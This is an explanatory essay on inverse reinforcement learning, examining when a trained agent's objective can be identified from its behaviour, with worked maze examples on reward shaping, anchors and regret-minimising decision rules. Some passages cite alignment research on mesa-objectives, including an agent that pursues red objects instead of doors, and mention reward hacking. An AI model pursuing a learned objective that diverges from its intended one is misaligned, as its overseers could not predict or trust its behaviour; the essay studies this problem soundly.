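# Can a trained agent's objective be identified from its behaviour when several decision rules fit the data?

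## What does it mean to identify an agent's objective from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000. Economists study a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they infer people's preferences from decisions made over time, such as when to buy and sell a car. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share a difficulty, which is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

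Most researchers in either field assume that the agent maximises an expected reward, perhaps with some noise, and try to identify that reward. For a trained agent, that assumption is open to doubt. The same choices might come from an agent that limits its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the options it did not take. An observer who has only the behaviour must then infer both the agent's objective and the decision rule it uses to pursue that objective. Changing the inferred rule can require changing the inferred objective, and vice versa.

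### A small task

Suppose the agent is a program that has to find its way through a maze to a door. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the layout of the maze and the agent's square. An action is a move open to the agent, here a step north, south, east or west. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state, such as 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for every other step. The policy is the rule, as seen from outside, that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of going east at a particular fork.

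A transition rule and a discount factor complete the Markov decision process. The transition rule determines which state follows from each action, and the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At a discount factor of 0.9, a door the agent reaches on its fifth step is worth about 0.66 at the start, and one it reaches on its tenth step is worth about 0.39. An agent that maximises discounted reward therefore takes the shorter route.

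An observer who watches an agent for long enough learns its policy, at least in the states that come up. She does not see its reward function or its decision rule, which is the way the agent turns its objective into choices. Rawat and Rust follow usage in their field and treat "decision rule" as another name for the policy, but the two need separate names because several rules can produce the same policy. Suppose a driver takes the shorter of two roads on 70% of mornings. He may choose partly at random, or he may choose perfectly each time using information the observer cannot see, such as the traffic news. Econometricians usually assume hidden information, while much of machine learning builds randomness into the agent's choice. Rawat and Rust show that under one standard assumption about the hidden information, both accounts lead to the same formula for the choice probabilities.

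### Three things called "the objective"

An agent's objective is what its choices are supposed to achieve, written as a reward or utility function. For a trained agent, "objective" can mean three different things. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives each a name.

The *base objective* is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible agents. In the maze, it is the reward of 1 for reaching the door, and an engineer can look it up in the code.

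The *mesa-objective* is the internal standard a trained agent uses to score possible plans or outputs when it searches for a high-scoring one. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for agents that run such a search. Training produces this standard without a programmer writing it down, and the standard need only have led to good results on the training mazes. A trained agent may have no such standard, because whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching over ways to do so.

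*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) defines a goal more broadly, as a representation that controls behaviour through some principle of rationality and combines with new knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by changing the world. For example, they move the water in a maze that a rat has learned, and if the rat stops going to the old spot with very little retraining, they take that as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. This evidence is still behavioural, but it depends on an intervention, so someone who only watched the learned routine would not have seen it.

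An agent's *behavioural objective* is the objective it appears to be optimising. Hubinger and colleagues propose defining it more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. They took the idea from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which used it to define a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model that trains an agent and the reward function that the agent's policy seems to optimise.

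The proposal is less exact than it sounds, because "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning has no agreed meaning. For example, it doesn't specify how rational we should assume the agent is. If the agent turns into a dead end in one maze out of ten, an observer who assumes it never makes mistakes must conclude that it places some value on dead ends, while an observer who allows for mistakes need not. Mistakes are to be expected, and Leike and colleagues list several causes, including overly sparse rewards, stalled training and too little exploration. A gap between the training reward and the recovered reward may therefore reflect incompetence as easily as a different objective.

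The observer also has to assume which actions are available to the agent. If a corridor looks passable to the observer but the agent cannot make the turn into it, the observer will wrongly infer that the agent dislikes that corridor. More than one reward function can also fit the behaviour perfectly. Rewards of 1 and 2 at the door both make the shortest route optimal, and a reward of 0 everywhere makes every route optimal, including the shortest. A definition that refers to *the* recovered objective therefore needs a rule for choosing among such reward functions.

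Hubinger and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that any system arguably has a behavioural objective, because one can always assign 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. That may be the only behavioural objective available for a bottle cap, and it is useless. They expect agents that search to have more informative objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent one. It therefore makes most sense to treat the behavioural objective as the reward function that best summarises what an agent does, where "best" is undefined until the observer states her assumptions.

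### What an inference needs

Those assumptions concern the data, the decision rule and the class of candidate objectives.

Theorists tend to assume more data than real observers have. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model an observer with unlimited data, who in the standard case knows the agent's policy in every state. Real observers have a finite record of behaviour in the situations that happened to arise. The forum essay *From personas to intentions* makes a related criticism of research on language models. It argues that cataloguing what a model does across one fixed distribution of prompts gives no principled way to distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour on those prompts, and it recommends adding evidence from the model's internals and from interventions.

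Skalse and Abate call the decision rule a behavioural model and treat it as a function *f* that maps a reward function *R* to a policy *f*(*R*). If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of data from that policy can distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. Most algorithms use one of three such functions. The agent may be strictly optimal. It may follow a Boltzmann policy, choosing better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value. Or it may maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. All three are versions of reward maximisation, and none accounts for regret.

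A class of candidate objectives that is too wide admits the bottle cap's empty objective, while one that is too narrow may leave out the agent's true objective. Abel and Ho report a 2021 theorem on the second problem. In any finite environment, there are ways to divide all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no reward function defined on single steps scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

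For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions on every run, whichever way it turns, and the acceptable policies are the two that turn the same way at both. If the reward scores each junction separately, left-left and right-right together earn the same total as left-right and right-left together. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones. An observer who searches only among such reward functions will not find this agent's objective, however long she watches.

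The data and the assumptions *identify* an objective when only one candidate is consistent with both. When several are, the objective is *partially identified*, and the answer is the whole set. Identification always depends on the assumptions. An observer who is unsure of the decision rule has to keep every pair of rule and objective that fits the data. Considering more rules can enlarge this set but never shrink it.

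It is often unnecessary to narrow the candidate objectives to one. Doubling every reward doesn't change an optimal agent's choices, and Abel and Ho stress that the numbers in a utility function have meaning only through the preference ordering they represent. In Skalse and Abate's framework, ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every candidate that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Better routes are enough for a navigation service even if its account of drivers' motives is wrong, but someone who wants to know an agent's objective needs a correct account of it.

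### "Reinforcement learning" and "regret"

"Reinforcement learning" can mean a method for making agents or a theory of how agents choose and learn. The method is a family of algorithms that adjust a program by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Models of animal and human learning inspired these algorithms, as Rawat and Rust note, and cognitive scientists still use those models to describe learners. In a common version of the theory, the learner keeps a running estimate of each option's value, adjusts it after each payoff and tends to pick the option with the highest estimate. An agent can fit one sense without the other. A network trained by reinforcement learning may keep no running estimates once engineers freeze its weights, and a person whom no engineer trained may learn from payoffs as the theory describes.

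"Regret" has three senses that matter for inference. At a fork in the maze, an agent can take the left corridor, which is short but sometimes blocked, or the right one, which is long but always open.

*Hindsight regret* is what an agent would have earned over past rounds under the best alternative in a reference set, minus what it did earn. After a hundred runs in which the agent could go left or right, for example, the reference set might consist of always going left and always going right. An observer who knows the payoffs can calculate this regret for any agent, even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it.

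An agent with *anticipated regret* considers, before it chooses, how far each option might fall short of a better one, and lowers its valuation of that option accordingly. It may therefore pass over the corridor with the higher expected reward.

*Minimax regret* is a complete rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each corridor, the agent finds the largest shortfall it could suffer in any possible maze, then takes the corridor where this shortfall is smallest. The agent doesn't need to estimate how often the left corridor is blocked.

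An agent that only maximises expected reward can still end up with very little hindsight regret, so low regret is not evidence that the agent considered regret when making its choices.

### Training on reward does not settle the matter

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that knowing which reward was used in training does not tell us what the agent is trying to get. On his account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but nothing in the process requires it to represent the reward or act for its sake. Turner's criterion for a "reward optimizer" is that the agent reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Ordinary training never presents this choice, because the reward and the finished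 task arrive together. Training does favour agents that collect reward, but where reward comes exactly when the agent reaches a goal, it equally favours agents that reach the goal.

Turner confines the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's claim for a broad range of algorithms. Convergence theorems give Gwern's view some support. Rawat and Rust explain that Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, converges to the correct values if the step sizes are suitable and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Turner answers that no real-world agent explores like that. This seems right, but more importantly, even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a policy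 that earns the most reward, and such a policy is compatible with more than one aim.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that an agent that pursues reward, an agent with a bundle of context-dependent patterns and an agent with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Turner concedes in his later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that researchers have no reliable test for why an AI system took a given action. The training reward is therefore a natural candidate for the agent's objective, but there is no special reason to prefer it to the others.

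### Where two objectives part

People want to know an agent's objective so that they can predict what it will do in new situations. The policy is enough to describe what it has already done. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that it is hard to predict the effect of a lower one from past sales. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what people would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. If other preferences had fitted the same sales but implied a different response to the tax, Gillingham and colleagues could not have used the data to choose between the forecasts.

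Skalse and Abate prove a general version for the three standard decision rules. The remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless when the recovered reward is used in the environment where the agent was observed, but the recovered reward is not guaranteed to work in a different environment.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze example in which two objectives fit the same behaviour. Every door in the training mazes is red, and nothing else is. A reward of 1 for reaching a door is therefore equal to a reward of 1 for reaching something red at every step the agent could take. The agent behaves the same with either objective, whether it maximises reward or minimises regret, so watching more training runs will not help an observer tell which objective it has. The behaviour differs in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where an agent with the first objective goes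 to a door and an agent with the second goes to a red object.

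## If the agent maximises reward, how much of its reward function can be recovered?

Suppose the observer knows the agent's decision rule, which is to maximise expected discounted reward. She also knows its discount factor, where each action leads, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. Only the reward function is unknown, but she still cannot recover all of it. She can recover more if the agent sometimes makes mistakes.

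### An agent that never makes mistakes

Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward that action *a* brings in state *s*, and γ for the discount factor. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and *V*(*s*) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it acts optimally. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest *Q*, so *V*(*s*) is the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among the actions available in *s*.

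Each choice gives the observer an inequality, because the action the agent took has a *Q* at least as high as the alternatives. If the agent goes east at a fork, the observer learns that east is no worse than north, but not how much better it is, if at all. Ng and Russell derived these inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inequalities are linear, so the candidate rewards form a convex region with flat sides.

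That region always contains the constant rewards and, if rewards can depend on actions, the bottle cap's empty objective. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that selects the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so an algorithm should not treat them as clearly better than the alternatives. A more basic problem is that the behaviour gives no evidence that the agent's own reward has the widest margin.

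### An agent that makes mistakes

In the maximum-entropy model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. Entropy is highest when the agent takes all actions equally often. The best policy under this combined goal is a Boltzmann policy:

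π(*a*|*s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / λ), with *V*(*s*) = λ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / λ)

The agent chooses almost at random when λ is large and approaches the optimal agent as λ falls towards 0. Some algorithms use the ordinary optimal values in the same formula instead of values that include the bonus. The results on shaping below also hold for these algorithms.

Taking logarithms shows why mistakes are informative. For any two actions *a* and *b* in the same state,

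*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*) = λ log(π(*a*|*s*) / π(*b*|*s*))

If λ is 1 and the agent goes east 73% of the time and north 27%, east is worth 1 more than north. At 95% and 5%, east is worth about 3 more. An optimal agent would go east every time in both cases. These frequencies also rule out a constant reward, which would make all moves equally common in a maze with the same number of moves in every square.

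The observer needs λ to turn frequencies into units of reward. If she doesn't know it, she cannot distinguish an agent with strong preferences that chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences that chooses carefully, because doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the policy unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets λ to 1, as is usual, and measures all rewards in those units. This convention adds no information about the agent.

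Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent has hidden information, like the driver's traffic news. In their dynamic discrete choice models, this information is a private bonus or penalty added to each action's *Q*, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these private terms are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel distribution with a scale matching λ, the two models have the same equations for *Q* and the same policy. The proof depends on the expression λ log Σ exp(*Q* / λ), which is both the expected value of the highest total in the economists' model and the maximum of expected *Q* plus λ times entropy in the machine-learning model.

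No record of states and actions can therefore distinguish the two accounts. Both lead to the same set of candidate rewards, so this does not affect the inference of *r*, and theorems from either field apply in the other. In economics, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar described the remaining ambiguity in 2002, and machine-learning researchers published a matching result in 2021.

### Potential shaping

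The frequencies fix the gaps between actions within a state. They don't show how much of a gap comes from immediate reward and how much from what the action leads to, and potential shaping exploits this. Give each state any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and define a new reward:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

The agent now receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. To see that its policy stays the same, suppose that the value of each state under the new reward is *V*′(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*). The value of an action is then

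*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′) − Φ(*s*′)]

The two terms in γ E[Φ(*s*′)] cancel, leaving *Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*), which changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Substituting these values into the formula for *V* gives *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*), as supposed, and this is the only solution to the equations. The Boltzmann policy depends on *Q*′(*s*, *a*) − *V*′(*s*), where Φ(*s*) also cancels, so the policy is unchanged.

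The result also follows from summing the shaping rewards along a route. The amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves one step later, once the later amount is discounted. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is subtracted from the total for every route from that state, so shaping does not change an optimal agent's choices.

For a Boltzmann agent with known λ, shaping is the only ambiguity. If two rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ produce the same policy, the gaps between the *Q*-values of different actions in each state must agree. The difference *Q*₁ − *Q*₂ therefore depends only on the state and can be written as −Φ(*s*). The state values *V*₁ and *V*₂ differ by the same amount. Since each reward equals *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ E[*V*(*s*′)], *r*₁ − *r*₂ equals γ E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*), which is a shaping term.

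Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function gives both those values and the observed policy. They also count the unknowns. A maze with 100 squares and four moves in each has 400 rewards, one for each move in each square. The probabilities of the four moves in a square add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each square.

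Setting every state's value to 0 gives a simple candidate, *r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*), in which each action's reward is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, scaled by λ. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since no state is better than another. The reward is a more refined version of the bottle cap's objective. A reward of this form fits every Boltzmann policy perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the observer has found the agent's objective.

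### The locked door

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in room L. It can take a door to room R for a reward of 0, or a detour to R for a reward of −1. Once in R, it stays there and receives 1 at every step. If the potential is 0 in L and 5 in R, the shaped reward is 4.5 for the door (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0), 3.5 for the detour (−1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0), and 0.5 for each step in R (1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5).

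| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the door | 0 | 4.5 |
| Taking the detour | −1 | 3.5 |
| Each step in R | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total from L by the open door | 9 | 9 |
| Total from L by the detour | 8 | 8 |
| Total from pushing the locked door forever | 0 | 45 |

The totals are discounted. Under the original reward, R is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 on arrival, or 9 from one step before. The door's total is 1 higher than the detour's under either reward, so an optimal agent always takes the door, and a Boltzmann agent with λ = 1 takes it 73% of the time.

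Then someone locks the door, so that trying it leads back to L, and the agent knows this. Each reward stays the same function of state and action. An optimal agent with the original reward takes the detour, for a total of 8. With the shaped reward, it tries the door forever, because each attempt earns a reward of 4.5, for a total of 45. A Boltzmann agent takes the detour on 57% of its attempts to leave with the original reward, and practically never with the shaped reward.

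The 4.5 comes from the potential of R. Before the door was locked, lower rewards offset it once the agent reached R. Now the agent receives 4.5 at every push, with no lower rewards to offset it. If the observer recalculated the shaping for the new layout, the reward for the door would return to 0 and the two predictions would agree. She cannot do that because she doesn't know how much of the 4.5 comes from the potential.

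If rewards are attached to complete transitions, going through the door and bouncing off it count separately, and potentials attached in the same way remain harmless when the layout changes. But the agent never bounced off the door while it was open, so its behaviour places no limit on the reward for doing so, and the observer is left with no estimate of that reward instead of a wrong one.

### Questions with the same answer under every candidate

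Some predictions are the same whichever candidate reward is correct. Suppose the agent also has a window to R, at a reward of −3, and someone bricks up the door instead of locking it. The detour is then worth 8 and the window 6 under both the original and the shaped reward. The two rewards predict the same behaviour because the remaining actions still lead where they used to. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, for Boltzmann agents in general, every candidate reward predicts the same behaviour after someone removes options, as when a platform withdraws a product or a hospital restricts the treatments its doctors may use.

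They also show that the observer can compare how much reward any two policies would bring the agent, without knowing the reward function. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between two policies. She can even use λ log π(*a*|*s*) in place of the true reward, although she learns nothing from it about the agent's aims. van der Laan and colleagues use this result to build estimators with confidence intervals. The method works only for the dynamics and discount factor the agent was acting under, so it can't be used in the case of the locked door.

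An observer can predict how the agent will behave when an option disappears without knowing its reward function. But to predict how it will behave when an action has new consequences, the observer needs to fix the potential, either by assumption or with more data.

### Settling the potential by assumption

Econometricians usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, which they call the anchor action. Kang shows how the rest follows. For the anchor action, the formula for the Boltzmann policy becomes an equation for the state values alone:

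*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, anchor) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] − λ log π(anchor|*s*)

This equation has one solution. The observer can then calculate *Q* for every action from the observed frequencies, and subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. In the door task with λ = 1, suppose the observer knows that the reward is 0 for the door and 1 for a step in R. Then R has value 10, and L has value 9 − log 0.73, or about 9.31. The agent takes the detour 27% of the time, so the detour's *Q* is 9.31 + log 0.27, or about 8, and its reward is about 8 − 9 = −1.

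Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because some reward will fit the policy whatever value the observer gives the anchor. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can make predictions for a new environment wrong. Both are right, as changing the anchor in the example shows. Suppose the observer sets the reward in R to 0, perhaps because nothing seems to happen there. She still recovers −1 for the detour and fits the policy perfectly, but she now predicts that an optimal agent will push the locked door forever, because R seems to offer no reward worth a detour.

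An anchor, meaning an action whose reward is taken as known, has to be justified by something other than the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and it is reasonable to assume that those who have stopped get nothing more from the story. It is harder to find an action whose reward to a trained agent is beyond dispute. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward under some reference policy would work as well as an anchor, and that an observer might obtain this average from separate data in which rewards were recorded.

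Machine-learning researchers more often assume that reward depends only on the state. This removes most potentials, because a shaping term usually varies with the action, but some can remain. Suppose every action switches day to night or night to day. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1 from every night-time reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out such cases, which is roughly that the agent's actions must link all the states together.

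Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this assumption and learns a reward and a potential as separate functions. Rawat and Rust report a test in which experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An agent with the reward from this method developed a new crawling gait, while one trained with an earlier method, which doesn't separate the two functions, failed completely. However, Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only when the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are well connected and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return. The door task fails the first, since the door and the detour have different rewards in the same room.

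### Watching in more than one environment

Data from a different environment can determine the potential, although more data from the same environment cannot. Cao and colleagues consider two Boltzmann agents with the same reward function but either different discount factors or different dynamics. Each agent's policy is consistent with a family of reward functions, and the true one must belong to both families. If the discount factors or dynamics differ enough, the families share only the true reward function and versions of it shifted by a constant.

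The exact condition concerns two functions on the states, *w* for the first situation and *w̃* for the second. Suppose that, for every state and action,

*w*(*s*) − γ E[*w*(*s*′)] = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃ Ẽ[*w̃*(*s*′)]

where the tildes mark the discount factor and dynamics of the second situation. The two situations are sufficiently different if this can hold only when *w* or *w̃* is constant. Otherwise some shaping term is possible in both, and the observer cannot rule it out.

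An observer can meet the condition by watching the agent with the door open and then locked. With the door open, she learns that the door gives 1 more reward than the detour. With the door locked, a Boltzmann agent with λ = 1 takes the detour 57% of the time, from which she can calculate that a step in R gives 1 more reward than a push on the door. She now knows the three rewards up to a constant added to all of them. That constant never affects behaviour, provided it is added in every state, including any after the agent has finished its task.

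Watching agents with two different discount factors would not help while the door is open, because both actions lead to R and the gap between them is 1 however much the agent cares about the future. Different discount factors are informative where actions lead to different futures, and Cao and colleagues find that they are always enough in one standard class of control problems, those with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. To apply this result to trained agents, an engineer would normally have to train two of them, and the theorem applies only if they share an objective, which similar training doesn't guarantee.

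A deadline can partly substitute for a second environment. At the last step the agent has no future to consider, so if the observer knows the final reward, the agent's choices at that step reveal differences in immediate reward. Its earlier choices then show how it values different states. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the agent's actions can sufficiently change how long it spends in each state. The open door example fails this last condition too, because every route from L puts the agent in R after one step.

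Even when the condition holds, the reward can be hard to recover in practice. If the door in the second environment is locked only 1% of the time, the condition still holds, but the agent's use of the door falls only from 73.1% to 73.0%. The observer would need hundreds of thousands of choices to detect that change. Cao and colleagues note that when the two environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

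Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments, and assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish ambiguity that a better experiment could remove from ambiguity that no experiment could remove. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, so they treat the resulting reward functions as equivalent. If the reward is the same in every state, all behaviour is optimal, so no sequence of experiments can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

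With that exception, they prove that an observer who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as possible with only a logarithmic number of experiments. The door task suggests why so few are enough. The observer can keep the door locked and make the detour reach R with probability *p* and otherwise return the agent to L. An optimal agent takes the detour when 9*p* times the advantage of a step in R over a push on the door exceeds the detour's extra penalty. The observer can start with *p* at one half, then lower it if the agent takes the detour and raise it if not. Each experiment halves the range of possible ratios of penalty to advantage, so ten experiments narrow it about a thousandfold. Amin and Singh also show that if the observer must choose from a limited list of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close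 to the best possible plan.

All these results assume that the agent chooses well for each new environment, which is a strong assumption about a trained network whose weights no longer change. Suppose the Boltzmann agent learned its task with the door open and still chooses the door 73% of the time after someone locks it. The observer can find a reward that fits both sets of choices exactly, so she can't tell from the fit that the assumption is false. She will conclude that the reward for a step in R is only 0.31 higher than for a push on the door, when the true difference is 1.

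## When does regret-minimising choice explain the same behaviour?

Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for limiting regret in a single choice. For some sets of options, these rules pick the same option as reward maximisation, so an observer cannot tell which rule the agent follows. When they pick a different option, an observer who assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong objective.

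Suppose an agent in a maze has to choose corridor A or B without knowing which of two layouts the maze has. Its regret is the gap between what it gets and the best it could have got in the maze's actual layout.

| | Payoff in layout 1 | Payoff in layout 2 | Regret in layout 1 | Regret in layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corridor B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

### Minimising expected regret

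The simplest rule is to choose the option with the lowest average regret. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in state of the world *s*, which here is the layout, and *p*ₛ for the probability of that state. Let *m*ₛ be the best payoff any option gives in state *s*. The expected regret of option *a* is

Σ *p*ₛ (*m*ₛ − *u*(*a*, *s*)) = Σ *p*ₛ *m*ₛ − Σ *p*ₛ *u*(*a*, *s*)

The first sum on the right is the same for every option, and the second is the expected reward of *a*, so the option with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected reward. If the two layouts are equally likely, A has an expected reward of 4 and an expected regret of 2, while B has 3 for both. For each option, the two values add up to 6, the average of the best payoffs in the two layouts.

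This proof works for any number of options and states and for any probabilities. It also works for a Boltzmann agent, since adding a constant to the value of every option doesn't change how often the agent chooses each one. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether it minimises expected regret or maximises expected reward.

The equivalence extends to tasks with many steps, where it is a case of potential shaping. If the potential of each state is its optimal value *V*(*s*), the shaped reward of an action is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). This is the negative of the action's regret, so it is 0 for the best action. In the task with the door and the detour, the shaping changes only the reward for a step in room R, from 1 to 0. After someone locks the door, an agent that recalculates its regrets takes the detour, as a reward maximiser would. An agent that keeps the old regrets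 pushes the door forever, because pushing has a regret of 0 and the detour a regret of 1.

### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret ignores probabilities. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, trace the rule to Leonard Savage's 1951 reading of work by the statistician Abraham Wald. For a menu *S*, they define the regret of option *a* as

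*R*(*a*) = maxₛ ( max *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*) )

where the inner maximum runs over every option *b* in the menu. The agent chooses the option with the smallest *R*. In the maze, *R* is 4 for A and 6 for B, so the agent takes A. A reward maximiser that considers the layouts equally likely also takes A.

Minimax regret and expected-reward maximisation always agree when there are two options and two equally likely states. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the amounts by which A pays more than B in each state. If neither is negative, both rules accept A because it is at least as good in both states. If neither is positive, both accept B. Otherwise, suppose A is better in state 1 and worse in state 2. The largest regret is −*d*₂ for A and *d*₁ for B, so minimax regret selects A when *d*₁ > −*d*₂. This is equivalent to *d*₁ + *d*₂ > 0, which is when A has the higher expected reward.

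Reward maximisation and minimax regret can lead to different choices if the layouts are not equally likely. A reward maximiser prefers A only when the probability of layout 1 is above 0.4. If that probability is 0.3, A is worth 2.4 on average and B is worth 3.4, but an agent using minimax regret still takes A. The choices can also differ if there are more layouts. If a third layout has the same payoffs as layout 2 and all three are equally likely, A is worth about 2.7 on average and B about 3.3, so a reward maximiser takes B. The largest regret is still 4 for A and 6 for B, so an agent using minimax regret takes A.

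With two options and two states, an agent that uses minimax regret behaves exactly like a reward maximiser that believes the states are equally likely, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes about the layouts can't tell which rule it uses from these choices alone. If she knows that layout 1 is rare, she may conclude that the agent maximises reward but has a false belief about how common the layouts are. She could test this by giving the agent evidence of how common each layout is. A reward maximiser that takes in the evidence will eventually switch to B, whereas an agent that uses minimax regret will keep choosing A as long as layout 1 remains possible.

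On larger menus, a minimax-regret choice may be one that no belief can explain. This is consistent with a result that Chiesa and colleagues prove about weak dominance, where one option pays at least as much as another in every state and more in at least one. They show that discarding the dominated options and then minimising the largest regret leaves the same options as taking these steps in the opposite order. On a finite menu, at least one minimax-regret choice is therefore undominated, so an agent that avoids dominated options could be choosing by a belief or by minimax regret.

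An option can be undominated without having the highest expected reward under any probabilities. Suppose three corridors give rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in the two layouts. Their largest regrets are 10, 10 and 6, so minimax regret selects the third. Whatever the probabilities, one of the other two has an expected reward of at least 5. An observer who assumes that the agent maximises expected utility can explain its choice only by changing the utility function, so that a reward of 4 has at least half the utility of a reward of 10. She will conclude that the agent is averse to risk, even if its utility equals the reward.

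### Regret theory

David Bell, in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), suggested that people depart from expected utility because money is not all they care about. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel regret, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid it. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a similar theory in the same year. In their version, the agent prefers option A to option B if

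Σ *p*ₛ *Q*(*u*(*A*ₛ) − *u*(*B*ₛ)) > 0

where *A*ₛ and *B*ₛ are the outcomes of the two options in state *s*. The function *u* gives the utility of an outcome to someone who receives it without having chosen it. *Q*, which here is a different function from the action values above, determines how much a gap in utility counts. It is increasing, and *Q*(−*k*) = −*Q*(*k*), so a gap in favour of A counts as much as an equal gap in favour of B.

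When *Q* is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility, as Herweg and Müller (2019) note in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory*. Regret theory's distinctive predictions come from regret aversion, which means that *Q* is convex for positive gaps, so one large gap counts for more than two gaps of half the size.

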